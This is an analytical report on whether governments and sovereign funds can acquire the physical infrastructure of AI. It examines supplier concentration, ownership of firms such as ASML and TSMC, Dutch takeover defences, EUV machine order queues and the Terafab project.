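# Can States Buy the Physical Infrastructure of AI? Chip Factories, Specialised Equipment and Energy Assets

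## What the infrastructure is and what acquiring it means

The physical infrastructure of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the chips that train and run AI models, the factories and machines that make those chips, the data centres that house them, and the power plants and grid equipment that supply the electricity. Many governments want to control some of it. The 2025 *Strategic report* of ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, lists this push for "technological sovereignty" among the reasons for spending on new factories. Several governments have money to spend, in state budgets or in sovereign wealth funds, which are investment funds that states own. What they can buy depends on how the parts of the infrastructure fit together and what each government wants them for.

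### From the wafer to the power station

Chips are made on thin discs of silicon, called wafers, in factories called fabs. Machines deposit a film of material on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive layer, project a pattern onto that layer, develop it, and etch away the unwanted material. For some layers, they also bombard the wafer with ions to adjust its electrical properties. They repeat this cycle for each layer, up to a hundred times according to the German optics company ZEISS. ASML says the whole process, from wafer to finished chips, can take hundreds of steps and up to six months.

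Projecting the pattern is the job of lithography, and it sets how small the features on a chip can be. Engineers use a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD is the smallest feature the machine can print, λ is the wavelength of the light, NA is the numerical aperture (how well the optics gather and focus light), and k₁ is a factor for other refinements of the optics and the process. Most layers on most chips are printed by machines that use deep ultraviolet light, with wavelengths of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre) or more. ASML has two Japanese competitors in this market, Canon and Nikon. For the finest layers, chipmakers use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print with light of 13.5 nanometres and are sold only by ASML. ASML's product page *EUV lithography systems* gives a resolution of 13 nanometres for its standard EUV machines, with an NA of 0.33,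 and 8 nanometres for the newest, with an NA of 0.55. Both figures imply a k₁ of roughly 0.32, so nearly all of the gain between the two generations came from larger and better mirrors.

Much of the production time also goes into the mirrors. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. A laser hits 50,000 droplets of tin a second, twice each, and turns them into a plasma at around 200,000°C that gives off the light. The optical system that carries the light to the wafer has more than 35,000 parts, and Zeiss needs months to make one mirror. ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years. Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* reports that assembling a scanner, the complete machine, has taken around 22 weeks and that ASML is cutting this to 15 or 16. ASML cannot build more machines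 than Zeiss can equip with optics, and it warns investors that without Zeiss it would effectively have to stop doing business. Analysts call such a step a chokepoint because so few suppliers control it that losing them stops everything that depends on it.

Lithography machines are a small part of the equipment in a fab. Intel's undated guide *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* says a typical plant has 1,200 production tools, costs about $10 billion and takes three to five years to build. Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, a company that builds fabs, told an industry symposium that newer plants cost over $20 billion and can hold 2,000 tools, according to Semiconductor Digest. Builders first put up the shell, then fit pipes, ducts and wiring, and then install and connect the tools, according to the trade association SEMI. Blaschitz said that getting from permits and design to the first wafers takes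 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe, compared with about 20 for one very large fab in Taiwan. One fab is weak evidence of how fast a whole country builds, but his explanation, that Taiwanese contractors do this work every day, is plausible. After the first wafers, engineers still have to raise the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. This can take many more months at the leading edge, the most advanced manufacturing in volume production at a given time.

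The processor alone is of little use for AI. An AI accelerator, a chip designed for training and running AI models, sits idle when data arrives too slowly, so manufacturers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the processor. HBM consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and wired vertically. Memory makers produce these chips in their own fabs, and one bad chip can ruin a stack. Advanced packaging, which joins the processor and the memory stacks into one working accelerator, needs its own clean rooms, tools and experience. A state that owned a leading-edge fab could therefore still depend on a memory maker and a packaging plant abroad.

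Accelerators go into data centres, which also contain networking equipment, cooling and backup power. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) explains that air cannot remove enough heat once a rack of computers draws more than about 20 to 30 kilowatts, a level now common in AI clusters, so operators turn to liquid cooling. A single site can draw hundreds of megawatts.

Electricity reaches the site through a grid connection, which means both the wires and the permission to draw power through them. Transformers raise the voltage for transmission and lower it again at the site. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, winding copper by hand around a core of special steel. When a gas-fired plant supplies the electricity, its main machine is a heavy-duty gas turbine, which burns gas in compressed air and uses the hot exhaust to spin blades that drive a generator. The exhaust is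 hotter than the melting point of the blades' metal, so each blade needs fine internal cooling channels, and few foundries can cast such blades.

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) points out that a country can have enough electricity overall while one region lacks the lines to receive it. It adds that developers can sometimes plan or contract a large power plant faster than a high-voltage line, which needs land and permits along its whole route.

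### Who wants to acquire it, and why

A sovereign actor is a government, or a body that invests or operates for it: a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned company, a development bank or a public investment corporation. Sovereign wealth funds attract the most attention because of their size. IE University's *Sovereign Wealth Funds 2026* (2026) counts 109 of them, with $15.1 trillion in assets. That total overstates what they have available for acquisitions. *Concentration and Convergence* (2026), published by the funds' international forum, IFSWF, notes that direct investments are only a portion of the assets and that most of the rest is in listed shares and passive mandates.

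Officially, sovereign wealth funds exist to make money. Global SWF's *Call for Action* (2023) quotes a working group's 2008 definition of them as government-owned vehicles that manage assets for financial ends. IFSWF's *Santiago Principles*, a voluntary code of 24 practices from the same year, commits members to invest on the basis of economic and financial risk and return. A fund that follows this code can settle for two per cent of a chipmaker, because it seeks dividends and a higher share price and does not need to decide what the company makes.

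Governments often have other aims, two of which Japan's economy ministry (METI) names most clearly. In its *Economic Security Management Guidelines* (2026), "strategic autonomy" means avoiding excessive dependence on particular countries for goods that a population and its economy cannot do without. This is security of supply, and Institut Montaigne's *Unpacking Japan's Semiconductor Playbook* reports that the Japanese government approved grants of up to about ¥1.7 trillion for six chip projects to pursue it. "Strategic indispensability" means expanding the fields in which other countries need Japan. This is a source of bargaining power, because a state can withhold or offer what others depend on when it negotiates.

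In practice, institutions mix these aims. IE University classifies about 80% of the European Union's sovereign funds as "strategic", with mandates such as filling gaps in the market or strengthening particular sectors. It describes the investments of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund as industrial strategy carried out through capital markets. MGX, which the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala and the technology company G42 launched in 2024, invests specifically in AI. The aim matters when judging any purchase, because a small stake in a foreign chipmaker may be an excellent investment and still bring its owner no chips in a shortage.

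### Five ways to acquire

A state can buy the output, buy the equipment, buy the company or a stake in it, build with licensed know-how, or seize what someone else owns.

Buying the output means buying accelerators, or electricity under a long contract, while others own and run the factories and turbines. This option requires the least of the buyer but protects it least later, because the state must go back to the same sellers for the next generation of chips. A state that buys equipment, such as lithography machines for a fab or turbines for a power station, gets its own productive capacity, but it must also assemble the rest of the plant and find people to run the machines.

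Buying a company seems the most complete route because it brings staff, patents and contracts as well as machines. It also draws the most scrutiny. Through investment screening, many governments review foreign purchases of companies and can block them or attach conditions. A minority stake may be approved more easily, but it may carry few or no votes. If no company is for sale, a state can build its own plant and license the know-how from a firm that already has it. The licensor decides how much to teach and may well keep its newest process for itself.

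Seizure ranges from formal nationalisation to taking a plant by force. ASML lists the potential nationalisation of assets among its geopolitical risks, in a passage that also mentions its customers, suppliers and facilities in Taiwan. A state that seizes a plant doesn't need the owner's consent, but it still needs the cooperation of the firms that supply and repair the plant.

### Owning, controlling and operating

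Owning an asset, controlling it and being able to operate it are different things. Ownership is legal title. Control is the power to decide what the asset makes and for whom, and someone can have it without holding any shares.

An invented state, Norland, buys a modern fab outright, including the land, the clean room and every machine. A foreign company still owns the recipes it developed, which are the settings for each of the hundreds of production steps, and its licence allows Norland to make only car chips for one customer. Norland therefore owns the fab but does not control it. If the government then tears up the licence and orders AI accelerators, it gains control, because nobody in the country can overrule it, but it loses the ability to operate the fab. The engineers who understood the recipes go home and the toolmakers end their service contracts. Machines drift out of adjustment,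 spare parts run short, and the yield falls until the wafers are hardly worth the electricity used to make them.

Cruzes makes a related distinction between legal sovereignty, which rests on jurisdiction and formal ownership, and operational sovereignty, the capacity to observe, decide and act on a running system. Operational sovereignty combines control with the ability to operate, but it helps to separate these two because a state obtains them differently. Voting rights and contract terms can give a state control on the day of signing, whereas training a workforce to run a fab takes years.

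A government can use export controls to control infrastructure it doesn't own. These are laws that require a licence to sell a product or service abroad, or forbid the sale. Under Dutch, American and other laws, ASML needs a licence to export its EUV machines and some of its other products, so these governments can decide which countries receive the machines.

### The claim and its five conditions

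This report tests the claim that a state with enough money can acquire this infrastructure. Here, "acquire" means getting enough of it, soon enough and with enough control, to meet the state's aim. Under a looser definition the claim would be trivially true, since almost any government can buy a few accelerators or a small power station. Cruzes rejects the claim for data centres, writing that capital alone does not determine where AI can be built, but he argues from the slowness of grids and permits and does not test the point against a record of attempted purchases.

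Besides money, a purchase needs five things:

1. A willing seller. Measurements of market concentration and share ownership bear on this, because they give the number of possible sellers and identify who could accept an offer. The record of takeovers adds how owners responded to actual bids, though it leaves out the bids that nobody made because refusal seemed certain.

2. Government permission, from the seller's government and sometimes from a third country whose technology is in the product. The evidence here comes from takeovers that governments blocked or allowed on conditions, and from states that lost access to equipment through export controls.

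3. Delivery in useful time. Order books are the main evidence. They contain the backlog (orders accepted but not yet delivered, to which some makers add paid reservations), the lead time from order to delivery, and the slot reservations with which buyers hold a place in future production before they sign a firm order. A published queue does not reveal what a rich buyer might pay to jump it.

4. The ability to operate. National programmes to build chip factories are the best test, since they follow a state from the first grant to working chips, or to failure. People are likely to be part of the difficulty: ASML calls engineers with the expertise it needs scarce and says other industries typically cannot supply them.

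5. Continued access to parts, service and licences. Upgrades and maintenance brought ASML €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its revenue, according to Heise's *Lithography systems*, so its customers go on paying the maker long after delivery. What happens when that relationship breaks is visible in the states that suppliers cut off and in attempts to take control without the owner's consent.

The conditions a state must meet depend on how it acquires the infrastructure. A state that seizes assets does not need a willing seller, but seizure puts continued access most at risk. A state that buys only accelerators does not need a chipmaker's skills. Money may also secure some of the conditions, since a high enough price can change an owner's mind and high salaries can attract engineers. It seems less likely to win a licence from a foreign government that refuses one on national security grounds,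 although states do trade such permissions for other things. Cost estimates and strategic proposals are relevant to whether money can secure these conditions and how much would be "enough". Counts of who holds AI computing measure the combined result of all five conditions, so they cannot be used on their own to identify which one held a state back.

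## Measurements of market concentration and share ownership

A state looking for a willing seller needs to know how many firms make what it wants, and who owns them. Economists summarise the number and size of sellers with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of squared market shares in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A market with one firm scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with a hundred firms of 1% each scores 100. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. American competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

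### How few sellers there are

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, put many of AI's inputs on this scale, using data as of July 2026. High-bandwidth memory shows how the sum works. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply the whole market, and the largest of them has about 57%. A score of 4,174 then implies about 22% and 21% for the other two:

57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

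Dividing 10,000 by 4,174 gives 2.4, so the market is about as concentrated as one with 2.4 equal firms. The table applies the same division to the other layers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, dominates packaging. Gallium is a metal that some chips need.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Equal-sized sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
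| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

Akimitsu gives no index for AI accelerators, but one firm sells about 86% of them, and its share alone would add about 7,396 (86²) to the index. The paper's main finding is that concentration rises from the services people use to the physical inputs behind them. Copper mining is an exception, scoring only 1,206, less than cloud computing. The pattern holds for the chip layers, so a state has far more choice of suppliers for rented computing than for the means of making its own chips.

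The paper gives no concentration score for electricity. Akimitsu argues that the main limit on electricity is the wait for a grid connection, which a count of sellers would not measure.

The gallium figure measures concentration by country, whereas the packaging and memory figures measure it by firm. Concentration among firms bears on whether a buyer can find a willing seller, and concentration among countries on whether governments will permit the sale. The two can differ widely. In Akimitsu's data on the developers of frontier AI models, the index is around 500 by firm and above 5,000 by country. Memory also looks more concentrated by country. SK Hynix, the leader, and Samsung are both South Korean, so combining their shares gives an index of roughly 79² + 21², or about 6,700. A state that SK Hynix turns away can try Samsung, but if the South Korean government objects, only Micron is left.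 Leading-edge chipmaking is also highly concentrated by country, with 92% of it in Taiwan.

### Cheap inputs that nobody can replace

A sole supplier can charge a high price, and it can also refuse to sell. Akimitsu uses a standard result from the theory of costs to work out which of these threatens the buyer more. Let C be the cost of making one unit of a product, pᵢ the price of an input and xᵢ the quantity of it in each unit. The input's share of the cost is

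θᵢ = pᵢxᵢ / C

and the effect of its price on the cost of the product is

∂ ln C / ∂ ln pᵢ = θᵢ

A 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θᵢ%. If the input makes up 30% of that cost, a 10% rise in its price adds 3%.

An accelerator that costs €10,000 to make might contain €3,000 of memory and €1 of gallium (the figures are invented). If the price of memory doubles, the accelerator costs €3,000 more to make, a rise of 30%. If the price of gallium rises tenfold, it costs €9 more, a rise of 0.09%. But if no gallium arrives, the factory cannot finish the accelerator, and the other €9,999 of inputs are useless. Akimitsu therefore concludes that the danger with such an input is that it will be unavailable, and that its price hardly matters.

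Gallium makes up so little of an accelerator's cost that a rich buyer could pay a hundred times the normal price for it and add only 1% to the total. That price would give anyone with spare gallium a strong reason to sell. But a buyer can't get an input at any price if everyone who has it is unwilling or forbidden to sell. China, for example, banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

A buyer can also pay for a new source, but the index is a poor guide to how difficult that is. Gallium and EUV machines have almost the same score, yet a new source of gallium would be far easier to create. Gallium is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material for aluminium. According to Akimitsu, Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina and recover almost none of the gallium in it, although they could do so by adding a recovery circuit to existing plants. According to one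 assessment the paper cites, existing bauxite and zinc processing could supply five times current gallium production. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped making gallium because Chinese metal was cheaper. A state could solve that problem by guaranteeing a producer a minimum price, but it has no comparably simple way to create a second manufacturer of EUV machines to rival ASML.

### What the scores leave out

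An HHI depends heavily on how the market is defined. EUV lithography scores 10,000 only when treated as its own market; the score would be lower in a market for all lithography machines, which would include Canon and Nikon. Chip factory equipment as a whole looks less concentrated still, with five firms sharing 70% of sales, even though one indispensable machine has a single maker. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) cites work by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on how broad market shares can understate dependence on particular inputs that are hard to replace.

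Akimitsu defends narrow market boundaries, arguing that each layer is a single step that users cannot work around. This is true for a state that wants leading-edge accelerators, but a state that wants chips for cars can make them with deep ultraviolet machines, so the wider market is more relevant to it.

The choice of what to count matters as much as the choice of market boundary. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calculated an HHI from recorded business ties among 740 companies in AI computing and hardware. The result was 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 540 on the scale used here, which is equivalent to a market of about 18 equal-sized firms. This is a fifteenth of the score for advanced packaging. Both results can hold because a network can contain hundreds of companies and still depend on one of them for a particular step. The score for the single step is much more useful to a prospective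 buyer.

Some of Akimitsu's data are also indirect. The cloud score uses companies' revenue as a proxy for their installed computing capacity, and the memory and packaging shares are market research firms' estimates, which change from quarter to quarter. Errors in these figures probably matter little for the most concentrated markets. If TSMC's share of advanced packaging were 85% instead of 90%, its contribution to the index would still be 7,225. Errors could matter more for cloud computing, which is not far below the 1,800 threshold.

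More fundamentally, concentration is different from market power, a point Akimitsu takes from the economists Carl Shapiro, Steven Berry and Chad Syverson, among others. A firm may have a large share because it is better than its rivals, and it may be unable to raise prices if newcomers can enter easily or its customers are powerful. Berry and his co-authors warn against inferring market power directly from concentration and call for studies of each industry.

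A high HHI means that a state would have few alternatives if a supplier refused to sell, but it doesn't measure how likely a refusal is. A monopolist may be willing to sell to any customer who can pay, as ASML is with Intel, Samsung and TSMC, which compete with one another.

### Who owns the chokepoint firms

A state that cannot buy what it needs from the firms at these chokepoints might try to own them instead. Most of these firms are publicly listed, and most of their shares are in the free float, meaning that investors can trade them because they are not held by founders, parent companies or governments.

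Taiwan's government is already the largest single owner of TSMC. Its National Development Fund held 6.38% of the company in December 2025, according to TSMC's list of major shareholders. The list has a larger entry of 20.49%, but this covers American depositary receipts, which trade in New York and represent the shares of many different investors. The government of Singapore held 2.08%, and Norges Bank, the central bank that manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, held 1.81%.

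Foreign states have already bought nearly 4% of TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, but neither Singapore nor Norway has a representative on its ten-member board. One member represents Taiwan's National Development Fund, though even Taiwan's stake is too small to outvote the other shareholders. The Taiwanese government has more control over TSMC through its power to make the laws under which the company operates.

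Buying a stake in one of TSMC's plants abroad would not avoid this. At the end of 2025, TSMC owned all of its Arizona subsidiary, 72.65% of its Japanese manufacturing company and 70% of its German one, so its partners in Japan and Germany held minority stakes.

Siemens Energy makes gas turbines and grid equipment. Its former parent, Siemens, cut its share of the votes from 14.96% to 5.54% by 2 April 2026, according to Siemens Energy's *Release according to article 40 para. 1 WpHG* (2026). Hübner (2026) reports in *Letzter Siemens-Vertreter verlässt Aufsichtsrat von Siemens Energy* that by September Siemens was below 5% and had lost its claim to a seat on the supervisory board, which oversees management. Siemens had that claim as the former parent, so another investor with 5% should not expect the same treatment.

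According to *BlackRock And Goldman Stakes Reshape Siemens Energy Ownership And Governance Story*, on the investor site Simply Wall St, the American asset manager BlackRock held 7.83% of the votes in Siemens Energy and the bank Goldman Sachs held 6.5%. At the article's quoted share price of €167.22, a 5% stake in the company would have cost about €7.2 billion.

The German government gained some influence over Siemens Energy without buying shares. It gave the company a federal guarantee at the end of 2023, and Siemens Energy (2025) told shareholders that the guarantee restricted executives' pay. A state can attach such conditions to its help when a firm is in difficulty. This works best for the firm's home government, because the firm is likely to turn to it first.

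The other large turbine makers also lack a controlling owner. General Electric distributed the shares of GE Vernova to its own shareholders in 2024, which left the new company without a parent. The biggest registered holders of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries are Japanese trust banks that hold shares for others. Mitsubishi Heavy is Japan's largest defence contractor, so the Japanese government would probably resist a foreign state buying more than a small stake.

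By contrast, SK Square, an investment company in the same business group as SK Hynix, held about a fifth of SK Hynix's shares in 2025, and South Korea's public pension fund held several per cent. A buyer who wanted influence at SK Hynix would have one obvious owner to approach, SK Square, which could refuse.

### What 5% of ASML would buy

ASML has no dominant shareholder. *Corporate governance*, in ASML's 2025 annual report, lists only two investors above the 3% Dutch disclosure threshold: BlackRock with 6.83% and the American fund manager Capital Research with 5.09%. Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds 2.29%, according to Simply Wall St. The site classes the fund as an institution, so it shows governments as owning 0.01% of ASML.

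Blocks of several per cent of a company's shares seem to come onto the market. An ASML table from February 2025 lists Capital Research as holding 40.6 million of the company's shares. The figure a year later was 19.6 million, although a change in how Capital Research reports its holdings may explain part of the drop.

In October 2026 the company was worth some €586 billion, according to The Korea Times' *ASML's strong orders ease fears AI spending boom is running out*. The cost of a 5% stake follows directly:

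0.05 × €586 billion = €29.3 billion

ASML's *Annual General Meeting of Shareholders 2026* (2026) reports 384.9 million shares outstanding in March, so a 5% stake would be about 19.2 million shares and cost about €29.3 billion at roughly €1,520 each. The actual cost would be higher, because such a large purchase would push up the price, and the buyer would have to disclose its stake on reaching 3%. Even so, €29.3 billion is only about 0.2% of the assets that sovereign wealth funds manage, and a few of the largest funds could afford it.

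The stake would bring dividends, any gain in the share price and 5% of the votes. It would bring very little power, as the thresholds in ASML's rules show:

| Holding | Cost at €586 billion | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Shares worth €50 million | €50 million | Put an item on the agenda of a shareholders' meeting |
| 10% | €58.6 billion | Require an extraordinary shareholders' meeting |
| One third, if also a majority of votes cast | €195 billion | Reject a nominee to the supervisory board, or dismiss the whole board |

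The most accessible right requires a shareholding worth €50 million, which a state would have long before it reached 5%. The next requires 10%. A 5% holder cannot appoint anyone to the supervisory board, which nominates its own members and appoints the managers. Rejecting a nominee takes a majority of votes representing at least a third of the capital, so the holder would need allies with at least another 28%. The 25 largest shareholders together hold 29.44%, according to Simply Wall St, so they could not reach a third by themselves. If a majority votes against a nominee but represents less than a third of the capital, a second meeting can reject the nominee by a simple majority of votes cast. Even if shareholders dismissed the whole board, they could not freely choose its successors, because a court in Amsterdam would appoint one or more members at the management's request.

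Owning ASML shares gives a state no right to the company's machines. A state with a 5% stake would wait in the same queue as other customers, and ASML would still need an export licence to ship it an EUV machine.

A hostile buyer with a much larger stake in ASML could have its votes diluted. An independent body, the ASML Preference Shares Foundation, has an option to acquire as many new preference shares as there are ordinary shares, each with one vote. It may use this option when it believes that the interests of ASML or its stakeholders are at risk, for instance after a bid made without ASML's agreement. ASML says the foundation may also act against an investor who builds a substantial holding without making an offer.

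The foundation pays only the nominal value of €0.09 per share, or roughly €35 million for about 388 million shares. Only a quarter of that, less than €9 million, is due at the start. The foundation would get about half of all the votes. The state's 5% would shrink to about 2.5%, and a bidder who had bought every ordinary share for €586 billion would still lack a secure majority. A higher bid would not help, because it would not change the price the foundation pays for its shares.

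The option protects the company only temporarily. If the foundation has not asked ASML to buy back or cancel the preference shares within 20 months, ASML must call a shareholders' meeting to decide what happens to them.

ASML has issued no such shares so far, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig's page *The Dutch Defense Against Hostile Takeovers* describes the device as the most common Dutch defence of its kind. In 2008, a similar foundation intervened at ASMI, another Dutch maker of chip machinery, where activist shareholders wanted to dismiss the chairman and five supervisory board members and sell a weak business unit. DutchNews' *ASMI erects takeover defences* (2008) reported that the foundation bought 29.9% of the voting rights, which together with the founder's shares formed a majority that could block them.

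## Order books for chipmaking machines and chip capacity

Owning shares in ASML does not give a state any of its machines, so a state that wants EUV lithography machines has to order them like any other customer. How long it waits depends on how many machines ASML can build and how many of them other chipmakers have already ordered.

### The queue at ASML

ASML's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 included €4.1 billion from 17 EUV machines, or about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). The company expects to ship about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, up from 44 in 2025.

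In *ASML Holding NV* (2026), the transcript of an interview about the quarter, ASML's chief executive Christophe Fouquet said that the company's chipmaking customers expect demand for their chips to exceed supply until at least 2028. They are placing many orders for 2028, and some want to order for 2029 and even 2030.

ASML plans to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and hopes to add another 30% in 2028. The increases compound:

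1.30 × 1.30 = 1.69

Starting from 65 machines, this gives about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028. Fouquet said that would still not meet demand. ASML is now considering perhaps a dozen more, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026), which would bring the 2028 total to about 122.

A state that ordered today would be too late for almost all of ASML's standard EUV machines for 2027. By September 2026, ASML had nearly sold out of them through the end of that year, according to KSL's *Analysis-ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*. In July, it already had a significant number of orders for 2028, finance chief Roger Dassen told analysts on the call transcribed in Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

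ASML is holding off on accepting orders for 2029 and 2030, because Dassen does not want to fill those years with early customers and then turn away a later one. This policy helps newcomers, but ASML is also assessing whether customers will be ready for their machines. It now asks for down payments that Dassen called "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels. A rich government could easily afford a down payment, but to convince ASML that it was ready, it would presumably also need a site, a manufacturing process and people to run the fab.

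### Why output rises slowly

Assembly and mirror-making each take months, so neither ASML nor Zeiss can respond to a surge in orders within a quarter. Fouquet said in July that all the increases then under discussion would come from better use of existing clean rooms, and that the question was how fast ASML could carry them out. He credited the higher output in 2026 to work on the supply chain, manufacturing and the teams that install machines at customers' sites. A shortage of trained people in any of these areas would delay the others.

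Zeiss may no longer be the tightest limit. In October, Fouquet said that ASML's suppliers, including Zeiss, were not holding it back, according to Khaleej Times. But he was reassuring investors, and a further increase could well make the optics the limit again. The website Live in the Future also lists German laser engineering as a physical limit. ASML also cannot fill the gap with older machines, because its 3600D uses Zeiss optics specific to that model, and Dassen expected ASML to sell almost all of the remaining machines in 2026.

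New buildings will come too late to ease the current shortage. ASML began building a second industrial campus, in Eindhoven, on 8 September and expects to complete the first phase in 2029 (ASML, 2026). That phase will house at least 3,000 employees, but most of them will move from existing sites.

ASML can also raise its customers' chip output without building more machines. Its next standard EUV model, due in 2027, will process 260 wafers an hour, up from 230 today. Dassen estimated that with the faster mix of models planned for 2027, 30% more machines would provide about 45% more wafer capacity. ASML also sells upgrades for machines already in use, which Intel, Samsung and TSMC can install without building new clean rooms, but these don't help a state that has no fab.

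### How many machines a new fab needs

The number of EUV machines a fab needs depends on how many wafers it starts each month (W), how many layers of each wafer it prints with EUV light (L), and how many wafers a month one machine can handle if it prints one layer on each (C):

N = W × L / C

One phase of a modern leading-edge fab for processors typically starts about 20,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab*. For N2, TSMC's 2-nanometre process, Live in the Future gives 20 to 22 EUV layers. A post on the industry forum SemiWiki quotes ASML's own rule of thumb, which dates from 2018, that one machine can print one layer on about 45,000 wafers a month. With 22 layers, the sum is:

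N = 20,000 × 22 / 45,000 = 9.8

The fab would therefore need ten machines. At about $200 million each, they would cost $2 billion, a small part of the price of a leading-edge fab. They would take up 12% of ASML's planned output for 2027, or 9% of the 110 machines it hopes to build in 2028.

C is the least certain number. Live in the Future suggests 55,000 to 60,000 for today's faster machines. An older estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis is much less favourable, with ten machines needed for about 15,000 wafers a month on TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

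*Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026* (Chen) examines a fab that prints five EUV layers on 100,000 wafers a month. Five machines would be enough if each processed 174 wafers an hour for 80% of the time. A filing about the fab implies that it needs 15 to 20, perhaps because the chipmaker exposes each wafer for longer or because the machines are often idle. Chen acknowledges that the filing may be wrong. The table applies these estimates to a fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month and rounds up to whole machines. It assumes 22 EUV layers in every row except the SemiAnalysis one.

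| Basis for machine speed | Machines needed | Share of 85 (2027) | Share of 110 (2028) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, fast case | 5 | 6% | 5% |
| Live in the Future, upper figure | 8 | 9% | 7% |
| ASML's 2018 rule | 10 | 12% | 9% |
| SemiAnalysis | 14 | 16% | 13% |
| Chen, slowest case from the filing | 18 | 21% | 16% |

Ten is a reasonable middle estimate, so the dozen extra machines that ASML is considering for 2028 would be about enough for one such fab. The fab would also need deep ultraviolet machines. ASML (2026) put its capacity for immersion machines, the most advanced of these, at around 130 in 2026 and planned to increase it by 30% in 2027.

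The queue may delay a new fab less than it seems. Blaschitz's figure of about three years to first wafers in Europe or the United States means that a state starting now would not have a clean room ready for EUV machines until late 2028 or 2029, and ASML has not yet begun to accept orders for 2029. The wait would be a bigger problem for a state that already had an empty building or wanted chips within two years.

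### The queue for finished chips

A state that wants accelerators without owning a fab depends on the output of TSMC and the memory makers, much of which other buyers have already reserved. In a July interview published by the company, ASML (2026) said that processor and memory makers were getting long-term agreements with their customers. These agreements give chipmakers the confidence to expand but leave less output for later buyers. ASML did not name the buyers or say how much they had prepaid.

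Fouquet said in May that customers had told ASML they were sold out of memory for 2026, according to Newsquawk's *ASML CEO says AI investments translate into a "lot of demand"*. The shortage has raised the price of both HBM and ordinary memory. Memory makers are spending heavily in response, and in July ASML expected its system sales to them to grow by more than 75% in 2026.

TSMC sounds less worried about its own supply of machines. It said in July that it did not expect equipment to limit its expansion, and in October it kept to its plan to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, according to Khaleej Times. TSMC is ASML's top customer and may expect ASML to serve it well. If so, any shortage of machines would mainly affect smaller customers and newcomers.

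Tesla's experience shows that a wealthy buyer can still lose its place in the queue. TecnoAndroid's *Terafab valuta 100 macchine EUV da ASML* attributes much of the delay in Tesla's AI5 chip to its design partner, Global Unichip, which had limited capacity at TSMC and reportedly gave it to more profitable orders from Microsoft and Google. Global Unichip made that decision, so it is weak evidence of how TSMC chooses among customers. It does suggest that a state could move up the queue by offering more profit per wafer. Microsoft and Google could then raise their offers, and they are likely to place large orders again.

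A state that had its own accelerator made would need processors, HBM and advanced packaging, and the scarcest of them would limit how many accelerators it got. Suppose Norland secures 100,000 processors, enough HBM for 60,000 accelerators and enough packaging for 40,000. It gets 40,000 accelerators, and the remaining processors go unused. In Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says Elon Musk is 'very serious' about TeraFab chipmaking megaproject*, Fouquet describes packaging tools as only "a small leg" of ASML's business, so ASML's order book is a poor guide to the packaging queue. TSMC would probably do the packaging even if another company made the processors. A state could avoid having to match the three supplies by buying finished accelerators from an established designer, but it would then compete with every other buyer.

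### Terafab, a rich newcomer

Terafab, a joint venture of Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX, is the best current test of how far money gets a newcomer in these queues. Musk announced it in March 2026 with an initial investment of $20 billion. He wants to make and package processors and memory at one site in Texas. Intel joined in April and plans to contribute 14A, its next manufacturing process.

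Terafab has told equipment makers that it wants to start a million wafers a month some time after 2032, 700,000 of them for memory, according to *Elon Musk's Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* (Tom's Hardware). The first phase in Grimes County is to cost $16.8 billion, and the total could reach $119 billion if later phases go ahead.

SpaceX reportedly ordered chipmaking equipment in April, months before it announced the Grimes County site. In the summer, Terafab told ASML that it might need up to 100 EUV machines between 2027 and 2030, according to a report by The Information, relayed by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 in *馬斯克晶圓雄心！傳Terafab向ASML提出採購100台EUV、價值400億美元*. Stating a possible need is a much weaker commitment than placing a firm order with a down payment. The project's other major suppliers include Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States and Tokyo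 Electron of Japan.

The reported value of $40 billion assumes $400 million per machine. That is the price of High NA machines, the newest EUV generation, and standard machines cost about half as much. Intel's 14A process uses both, so the real bill would probably be lower. If ASML built 85 standard machines in 2027 and 110 in each of the next three years, 100 machines would equal about 24% of the total:

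100 / (85 + 3 × 110) = 100 / 415 ≈ 0.24

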